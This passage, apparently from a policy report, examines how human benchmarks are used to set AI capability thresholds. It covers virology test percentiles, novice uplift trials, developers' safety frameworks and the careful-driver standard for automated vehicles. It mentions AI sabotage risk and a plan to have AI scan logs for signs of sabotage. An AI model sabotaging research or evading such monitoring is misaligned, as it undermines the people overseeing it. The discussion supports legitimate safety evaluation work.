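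The last column takes account of where each line starts as well as its slope. The formula with B alone assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0, but the fitted lines don't pass through that point. Romero and colleagues add half a level when they convert a success rate into difficulty. Undoing that step gives

p = 10^(0.5 − c − 4m)

for level 4, where *c* is the line's starting value. For volume, *c* is −0.55 and *m* is 1.50, which gives 1 person in 89,000. The gap between volume and knowledge shrinks from a factor of about 1,600 to about 65, which is still far too large for a common scale.

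The bases are uncertain because each line has at most five points. For volume, the line explains 65 percent of the variation among those points. If there were five points, one standard error either side of the slope would put the base between about 7 and 137. By the simple formula, level 4 could then mean anything from 1 person in 3,000 to 1 in 350 million. For knowledge, the range is about 3 to 9, which overlaps the range for volume, so the data don't firmly establish that the two bases differ.

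For social cognition, which covers reasoning about what other people believe and want, the slope was negative. Taken literally, this means more people succeed at the tasks that the rubric rates as harder. Romero and colleagues attribute the result to having very few examples at levels 3 and 4. They are probably right, but there is still no usable scale for social cognition, which a rule about manipulation would need.

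They propose revising the rubrics where the base is far from 10. Some volume and attention tasks would move up a level, and some comprehension tasks would move down to make room for harder ones. This would make the levels more comparable if the estimated success rates were sound. For the rarest abilities, those estimates depend almost entirely on the language models, since none of the five tests was designed to identify one person in a million.

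### Infants, the ill and the unschooled

A person picked at random from the whole world might be a baby or have advanced dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a standard based on healthy, educated people. They also note that the world population changes over time and that very large countries such as India and China could dominate it.

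Excluding infants and children from the reference population changes a threshold near the middle of the distribution a great deal but barely affects one set at rare ability. Suppose everyone under 15, roughly a quarter of the world's people, fails every task on a test. A system at the 50th percentile of everyone would then be at only the 33rd percentile of those aged 15 or over. A task that 1 person in 1,000 can do would become one that 1 in 750 can do, which lowers it by only an eighth of a level on a base-10 scale. On a scale with a base of 1.6, the same exclusion would lower every task by 0.6 of a level. Excluding people with severe cognitive illness would have a similar but smaller effect.

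Adults without schooling raise a different problem, because they may be able to do a task but fail a test of it. Someone who can't read will fail a written logic puzzle however well they reason. The prompt is about how people would do "under similar exam conditions", which for PISA means a written exam. Counting people who can't read as failures makes a reasoning scale partly a measure of literacy, but if they are left out, the scale no longer represents the world population.

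Romero and colleagues reply that the choice of population matters less than it seems because it only fixes the units, much as the definition of a metre does. Once the scale exists, anyone can place a narrower group on it, such as 15-year-old students or healthy adults, and compare AI with that group. This is a good answer for a single ability, but the project aims to make different abilities comparable, and it fails at that if the estimates for the world population are accurate for reasoning but wrong for knowledge.

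A statement about humanity as a whole should count infants, but a legal threshold can leave them out because they don't compete with AI for jobs or misuse it. The reference population for a rule about jobs should include unschooled adults, because many of them work. Testers would need to test them with spoken or practical tasks.

### The OECD's levels in words

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human abilities, but they don't estimate how many people can do any given thing. They cover nine domains: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels, described in words, which range from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of human ability in that domain (level 5).

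A core group of 30 specialists in computer science, psychology and assessment developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. They used test results where they could and expert judgement elsewhere. Using expert judgement lets the OECD cover abilities such as social interaction, for which few good tests exist, but another group of experts could reach different ratings. It is also unclear how consistently a system must perform to reach a level. The OECD says in one place that a system must reliably show most aspects of a level, but its account of the method says that a system at a given level can simulate all of them.

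The published ratings describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD rated the best language models of the time at about level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. No single level fit problem solving, because language models could understand problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but could reliably solve only the kinds of problem found at level 1. Models have improved greatly since then, so these ratings are of little use for judging current ones.

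The OECD's scales mix average and expert standards even at the top level. In vision, level 5 is performance equal to human sight, which most people have. In creativity, the OECD associates level 4 with the general population and level 5 with world-class creators, and one of its level 5 examples is writing an internationally bestselling autobiography. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That benchmark would require a system to match an ordinary person in vision but a world-class creator in creativity.

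For labour policy, the scales may be more useful without a reference population. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) takes a criterion-referenced approach, comparing AI's level in each domain with the level an occupation requires. The gap is smallest for administrative work and other routine information processing, and largest for jobs that depend on judgement, responsibility and understanding people.

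### Human groups on Epoch AI's capability index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI calls an index value by itself "an abstract number" because it isn't tied to anything familiar.

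The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to relate model scores to human ability by treating groups of people as models. It collected published human scores and sorted them into tiers. On its first scale, the average human had an ability of 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain expert, and GPT-5 was slightly higher at 2.81.

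The average human ranked above the domain expert until the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab dropped 8 of its 38 benchmarks. The index treats a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it, and for years they did badly on common-sense questions that nearly everyone can answer. Researchers had mostly given those questions to ordinary people, who got credit for solving something "difficult", while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams and scored lower.

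*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a later version from the same lab, restores the dropped benchmarks and gives each person or model four scores instead of one, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done independently, and older question-answering tests. The data cover only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, so the statistical model needs extra assumptions to produce a definite answer. One is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, so the order of those two tiers can't count as a finding.

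By late August 2026, the best AI models were above every human tier in scientific knowledge and had roughly reached the level of the skilled generalist on long tasks. On abstract puzzles, ten runs of the analysis produced two solutions that fitted the scores equally well. Six runs put the best models above the average human, and the other four put them below. A legal duty that began when AI passed the average human at abstract reasoning would have been in force under the first solution but not the second.

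The tier labels are also applied to whoever happened to take each test. The average human's score on one visual benchmark comes from three volunteers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the skilled generalist's score comes from one computer science doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first classed a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90 percent, as a top performer. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* classes the same person, with the same score, as a domain expert. The first version also assigned an estimated score of 89.8 percent on the exam-style benchmark MMLU to domain experts, while the second assigns it to top high-school students.

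Much of this uncertainty arises because very few researchers have given the same people both the common-sense benchmarks and the science exams. Testing a few hundred adults on both would show, at modest cost, where ordinary people and experts fall on each scale, so researchers would not have to assume the order in advance.

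## Expert percentiles and job roles in dangerous-capability thresholds

A rule about misuse often needs specialists as its reference population, because the worry is that a model could supply knowledge that few people have. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and what to do next, and reports the model's percentile among virologists. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety.

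AI companies' safety policies also refer to human ability, but they mostly name a kind of person a model could help or a job it could do. Neither approach directly estimates danger.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test computes a percentile

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test for which 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

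To get a human baseline, SecureBio asked each virologist only about methods they had declared to be strengths. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on all 322 questions.

SecureBio calculates the percentile by comparing the model with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. It doesn't compare those two figures directly because they come from different sets of questions. If a virologist got 6 of 25 questions right, the model must get more than 6 of the same 25 right to outscore them. The percentile is the percentage of virologists the model outscores, which was 94 for o3.

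The table adds percentiles for three other models from AI Frontiers' commentary on the results, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), and two from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Score on all questions | Percentile among virologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not stated | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75 |
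| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81 |
| o1 | Not stated | 89 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94 (AI Frontiers: 95) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 100 |

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist on the panel but still got nearly half of the questions wrong, so its score can rise further even though its percentile can't. That much room for improvement is unusual. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had come close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though VCT was an exception at the time.

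### Weaknesses of the virology percentile

The panel was small. The six percentiles below 100 in the table (taking 94 for o3) all fit a panel of 36 virologists, and no other panel size below 60 fits them. If the panel had 36 members, o3 beat 34 of them. Even if they were a random sample of virologists, the 95 percent confidence interval for o3's percentile would run from about 81 to 99, too wide to say with confidence whether o3 had reached a threshold at the 90th percentile. Beating all 36 also leaves some doubt, because a model that 8 percent of virologists could outscore would have about a 5 percent chance of beating the whole panel.

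Luck also affects each comparison when the subsets are short. Suppose every virologist would get 22 percent of questions right in the long run, a model would get 44 percent, and each virologist answers 20 questions. On a single run, the model would outscore only about nine in ten of the virologists, despite being twice as accurate. With longer subsets, its percentile would approach 100 with no change in its ability. On a different SecureBio biology test, one expert who had answered just two questions did at least as well as GPT-5.5. SecureBio still put the model at the 100th percentile, which is sensible, but a law would need to set a minimum number of questions per expert.

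The scoring magnifies differences in knowledge. The test-taker sees 4 to 10 statements and must pick out all the true ones to get any credit (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). If a question has five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 74 percent of statements correctly will get 22 percent of questions right, and someone who judges 85 percent correctly will get 44 percent. The gap between the virologists and o3 could therefore be only 11 points per statement.

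An answer on VCT is correct if it matches what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio was surprised that individual experts so often missed this consensus, and suggests that models are good at finding it because they have learned from many experts' writing. It also found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the answer key. If the models are right about those, the test understates their ability, and such questions will matter more as scores rise.

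The virologists were also restricted. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult language models or colleagues, according to Zhang et al. According to SecureBio's article, researchers stuck on an experiment usually ask several colleagues, so the baseline excluded their main source of help. Microsoft's first diagnosis study similarly did not let doctors use reference books.

Finally, models may refuse to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it did answer. Counting refusals as failures would make it look incapable, while ignoring them would leave a score based on a few questions that may be unusually easy. For a rule about misuse, testing a version without safeguards is better than either scoring method, since people who steal a model or bypass its safeguards won't face refusals. SecureBio's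 test of GPT-5.5 came closer to this because OpenAI had switched off the model's biological content filter.

### The argument from expert answers to danger

AI Frontiers argues that the VCT results are already alarming. The questions come from real laboratory work, so a high score is a reasonable proxy for useful skill, and the skills a vaccine researcher uses can also help an attacker. The risk has been low until now partly because only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes. The commentary argues that if a chatbot makes their skills available to hundreds of millions of people, the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude.

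The argument assumes that a shortage of advice is the main barrier for most people, and that someone without training can turn good advice into working experiments. SecureBio says that VCT doesn't measure hazardousness as such, because it covers standard methods that scientists use every day. SecureBio also says that asking a good troubleshooting question takes some expertise, though tutorials and the models themselves can help a beginner learn enough to ask one.

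Whether the assumption holds depends on uplift, how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Measuring uplift requires two groups of similar people, only one of which gets the model. The percentile compares the model with experts, but the model would change the abilities of non-experts most.

### Uplift on written questions

Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks and were each assigned to just one of these two conditions. Participants could choose among several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

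| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | Not stated in the text | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Zhang and colleagues say that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, though the novices may have had more time than the experts' 15 to 30 minutes. The written results come from only ten people.

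The models usually did better alone than with a novice. On VCT, o3 scored 43.8 percent in SecureBio's test, while novices with access to o3 and other models scored 27.7 percent. A model's own percentile can therefore overstate how well an untrained user will do with it. Models showed no benefit in one test, a long virology design task in which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58.2 percent without models and 53.4 percent with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help novices most with finding the right source, which they didn't need to do here.

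### Uplift in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five hands-on tasks, chosen to resemble the stages of work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no scientific instruction, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

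The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference.

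So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A conventional trial would need about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as this trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. They pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

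Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. Two in five participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture to them. In one task that required detailed knowledge of genetic sequences, models gave wrong answers, and novices had trouble spotting the errors.

These results count against the claim that, by mid-2025, expert-level answers had given novices expert-level skills. They are much less informative about current models, which are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because users may get better at asking for help and developers may build tools that guide them. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked and could tell good advice from bad.

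The trial was easier than a real project in some respects. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, split the work into separate tasks and left out acquiring materials. A model might help more with planning and purchasing than with handling equipment, and a laboratory trial would then miss some of the uplift.

### What evaluators should disclose about the people they test

Much of this criticism is possible only because the researchers described their participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is meant to make such disclosure routine in developers' reports on new models. It calls for reports to include the human results, any differences between the human and AI tests, who the participants were, and how the evaluators recruited them and encouraged them to do their best. Motivation matters because a virologist who rushes through the test for a flat fee sets a lower standard than one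 who earns a bonus for each right answer.

Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard, an evaluator without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. The evaluator should also state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, which a percentile alone doesn't determine. The standard covers only how well a developer reports an evaluation, so a company could satisfy it with a weak baseline described in full.

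### Job roles, uplift and outcomes in developers' frameworks

The leading developers have published frameworks specifying which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one, for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier to making them. Anthropic explains that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates would then no longer need to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

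The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". It reaches High in AI self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant as good as a strong "mid-career research engineer". As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also combines uplift, job roles and outcomes in its thresholds.

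| Developer | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training; at the higher level, replacing a leading specialist | Replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices; at the higher level, helping experts create a novel threat or completing the work without people | The equivalent of a mid-career engineer for every researcher; at the higher level, a superhuman AI researcher or a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time |
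| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Doing the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms at a similar cost, or substantially faster AI progress |

These thresholds name roles rather than percentiles. One clear advantage of naming a role, compared with a percentile of the general population, is that an evaluator can find many of the relevant specialists through their publications and ask them to judge a model's work. A few hundred specialists among 8 billion people are about 1 in 20 or 30 million, far too rare for Burden and colleagues' scale to measure by sampling.

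A job role is much harder to turn into a test. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, but a research engineer also chooses which tasks are worth doing, notices when a result looks wrong and remembers earlier failures. A model with uneven abilities might write more code than fifty engineers and still be unable to run a project for a month. It would not replace an engineer, but it could speed up research a great deal. OpenAI's High level allows for this because it requires an impact equal to an assistant's, not the ability to do everything an assistant does.

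Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. A junior researcher who spent most of 2024 writing code may now spend most of the day checking a model's code, so a test of "what junior researchers do" would need to be tied to a particular year. OpenAI, for example, compares its researchers' output with what they could do in 2024.

Uplift needs a dated baseline for a different reason, which is that small gains between models can add up. Suppose that each of five successive models makes a novice 20 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. Together they raise the novice's chance of success by a factor of about 2.5, but a rule that required each model to double the chance achieved with its predecessor would never take effect. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for novel weapons by comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. OpenAI's biology threshold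 uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

### Deciding that a model has reached the threshold

Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it argues from the available evidence in published reports, some of which it submits to outside reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and expert opinion and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests below the level of real concern, so that it has time to respond. Each company makes the final decision using its own judgement.

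It can be hard to judge whether a model has reached a threshold based on a job role. From March 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

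The new policy has two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models can replace Anthropic's entire research staff, a more demanding role than before. The second is an outcome, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold progress (9 × 9). For this second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, caused much of it.

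Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 2 means 81-fold progress in a year, and a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

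The cause of the acceleration was also difficult to determine. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but called its models a key factor in keeping the pace high since then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors, in an amended share prospectus, that the company had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research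 is going.

Relying on expectations makes sense because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice one until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models, and the prospectus doesn't say how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when.

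Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, which makes the crossing easier to announce. Instead, the company plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for signs of sabotage, and pursue ambitious research on security. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including protection against thieves with a government's resources, but Anthropic says it can't commit to those unilaterally.

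OpenAI has made a precautionary decision about cybersecurity. After testing a new model's hacking abilities and consulting experts, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

The standards "cannot rule out" and "has been shown" can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose the biology threshold were a doubling of a novice's chance of success. Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62 neither shows that models doubled it nor rules that out, so safeguards would apply under the first standard but not the second. When safeguards require proof of danger, a small or badly run trial delays them. If they instead apply until someone has ruled the danger out, a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to pay for a larger trial. "Cannot rule out" therefore creates the better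 incentive, though it will sometimes restrict harmless models.

### Deriving a threshold from estimated risk

Defining a capability threshold by a job role or expert percentile doesn't explain why safeguards should begin at that level rather than slightly below it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that companies have defined unacceptable systems by their capabilities, and draws on other industries for ways to limit risk itself. It recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds because risk is harder to estimate.

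This approach gives the limit a stated reason and lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently, so that a model with a small chance of helping to cause a pandemic doesn't face weaker rules than one with a large chance of causing minor fraud. Publishing the limit would also reveal the value judgement hidden in a phrase such as "significantly help".

A simple calculation shows how the derivation could work. Let N be the number of serious attempts per year to cause a particular catastrophe, q the chance that one attempt succeeds without the model, and u the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. If every attacker uses the model, then for small chances

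added risk per year ≈ N × q × (u − 1)

Suppose that society will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and that there are ten attempts a year. The largest acceptable uplift then depends on q:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | Largest acceptable uplift factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 11 |

The main difficulty is that all of these inputs are invented. Aviation regulators can estimate failure rates from millions of flights, but there have been very few biological attacks, and nobody knows how many people would try if success became more likely. Experts could easily disagree about q by a factor of 100, in which case the derived threshold could be anywhere from a barely noticeable improvement to an elevenfold one. Attackers' choices also depend on the safeguards, since a group that can't use one model may turn to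 another.

Expert forecasts are a doubtful substitute for data. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of participants with models and 12 percent of those without would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups' success and expected models to more than double the completion rate, but the trial found no such effect. They overestimated the danger of AI in that setting, but forecasters could equally underestimate it for a newer model or a more skilled user.

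A well-founded risk limit may still require a measurement that nobody can make. If a regulator followed the most cautious row of the table and required safeguards at an uplift of 1.1, a trial would have to distinguish a success rate of 6.6 percent from one of 7.3 percent. It would need about 23,000 people per group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The regulator would have to rely on written tests and expert judgement instead. It could more safely use a low VCT score to conclude that a model is not dangerous than a high score to conclude that it is.

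## The careful and competent human driver as a legal standard

AI companies' safety frameworks name a kind of specialist, such as a mid-career engineer, and leave evaluators to decide what that person could do. Vehicle regulators have had the same problem with self-driving cars, and in one regulation they solved it by defining the human driver numerically. The car must avoid the collisions that a "competent and careful human driver" could avoid, and an annex gives that driver's reaction time and braking force. Evaluators can therefore calculate which collisions the driver could avoid, without recruiting and testing motorists.

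### The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. A system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Regulators can judge what is preventable by simulating a competent and careful driver in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, and the car ahead brakes suddenly.

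The annex offers two models of this driver. The first is an attentive person with driver-assistance systems who can brake but not swerve. When another car cuts in, the driver's response time starts once the centre of that car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which is as far as cars normally wander. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver perceives danger only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.

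Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane, travelling at 40 km/h, starts to move in front of it. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, until the model driver brakes.

| What the model driver does | Time | Gap used up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluates the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Prepares to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
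| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

The collision is therefore preventable if the gap is at least 10 metres when the clock starts. At 11 metres, the model driver slows to the other car's speed with a metre to spare, so an automated car should also avoid the collision. At 9 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 14 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

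If the model driver reacted more slowly, more collisions would count as unpreventable. With a delay before braking of 1 second instead of 0.75, the necessary gap would be 11.4 metres, so the collision at 11 metres would become unpreventable. Choosing a reaction time has much the same effect as choosing a percentile, although the annex doesn't give a percentile for its values.

A separate rule on cut-ins turns out to be stricter than the model in this example. It applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must then avoid a collision if

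time to collision > v / 12 + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. Here the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the tyre reaches that point 0.72 seconds after the model's clock starts, the gap at the start would have been about 8.5 metres. The system would therefore have to avoid the collision at 9 metres, which the model driver could not. The drafters anticipated this, and expected automated systems to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

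The second model driver anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk. Since the regulation lets authorities take guidance from either model, the same cut-in could be preventable under one and unpreventable under the other. Neither model matches real drivers perfectly. In 38 near-crashes recorded during everyday driving, one of the models generally braked later than the people had, but those people were a favourable sample because they had all avoided a crash. Fixed values also describe only one driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, argues that they should reflect the variability of human driving.

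### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law uses almost the same phrase without the numbers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

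The statement is still a draft, which the government published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarizes parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

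The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport reasons that nobody has defined a higher one, and that adding requirements to the international rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. A new UN regulation on fully automated driving, No. 185, also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk.

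The draft describes careful and competent driving through ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. The Department believes that if vehicles behave in these ways, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This raises a question of construct validity. Smooth, law-abiding driving is a reasonable sign of safety in people, but a machine could do everything an examiner looks for and still fail in a situation that no human driver would find difficult. The Department itself warns that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

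The Department also considered two numerical standards that respondents had suggested. One would have required vehicles to have a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The other was a human percentile, which would have required performance similar to "the safest y% of human drivers". The Department adopted neither, because the necessary data would not exist when it had to authorise a vehicle.

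American figures suggest how much data would be needed. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was safer than average. Showing that it matched the safest tenth of drivers would take even more miles.

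### Why the standard is not the average driver

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a level of safety above the average driver's. The Department for Transport rejects the average because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Department's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British courts already hold human drivers to the careful and competent standard. In workshops for the government, members of the public accepted this standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

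The average is also a poor guide to what most driving is like. Suppose that people drive one mile in ten while impaired or distracted, and that those miles are eight times as dangerous as the rest. If the crash rate on careful miles is 1, the average rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7

A machine with the average human crash rate would then be 70 percent more dangerous than a careful driver, and more dangerous than human drivers are on nine miles out of ten, because a small amount of very dangerous driving raises the average far above the typical rate.

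Nobody appears to have estimated which percentile of real drivers counts as careful and competent. This is difficult partly because the phrase describes how someone drives at a given time, and the same person may be careful in the morning and exhausted at night. Crashes are also too rare to rank individuals. Human drivers in four American cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study reported by Smart Cities Dive. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would have one such crash every 25 years. Two thirds of exactly average drivers would have none in a decade, so a clean record is weak evidence of a driver's percentile.

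The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a different definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one who would qualify for admission to the training programme for driving examiners. Such a driver is probably at a high percentile of driving ability. The definition is also practical because examiners already know how to recognize such a person.

### Crash rates against human benchmarks

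Once self-driving vehicles are on the road, researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
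| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |

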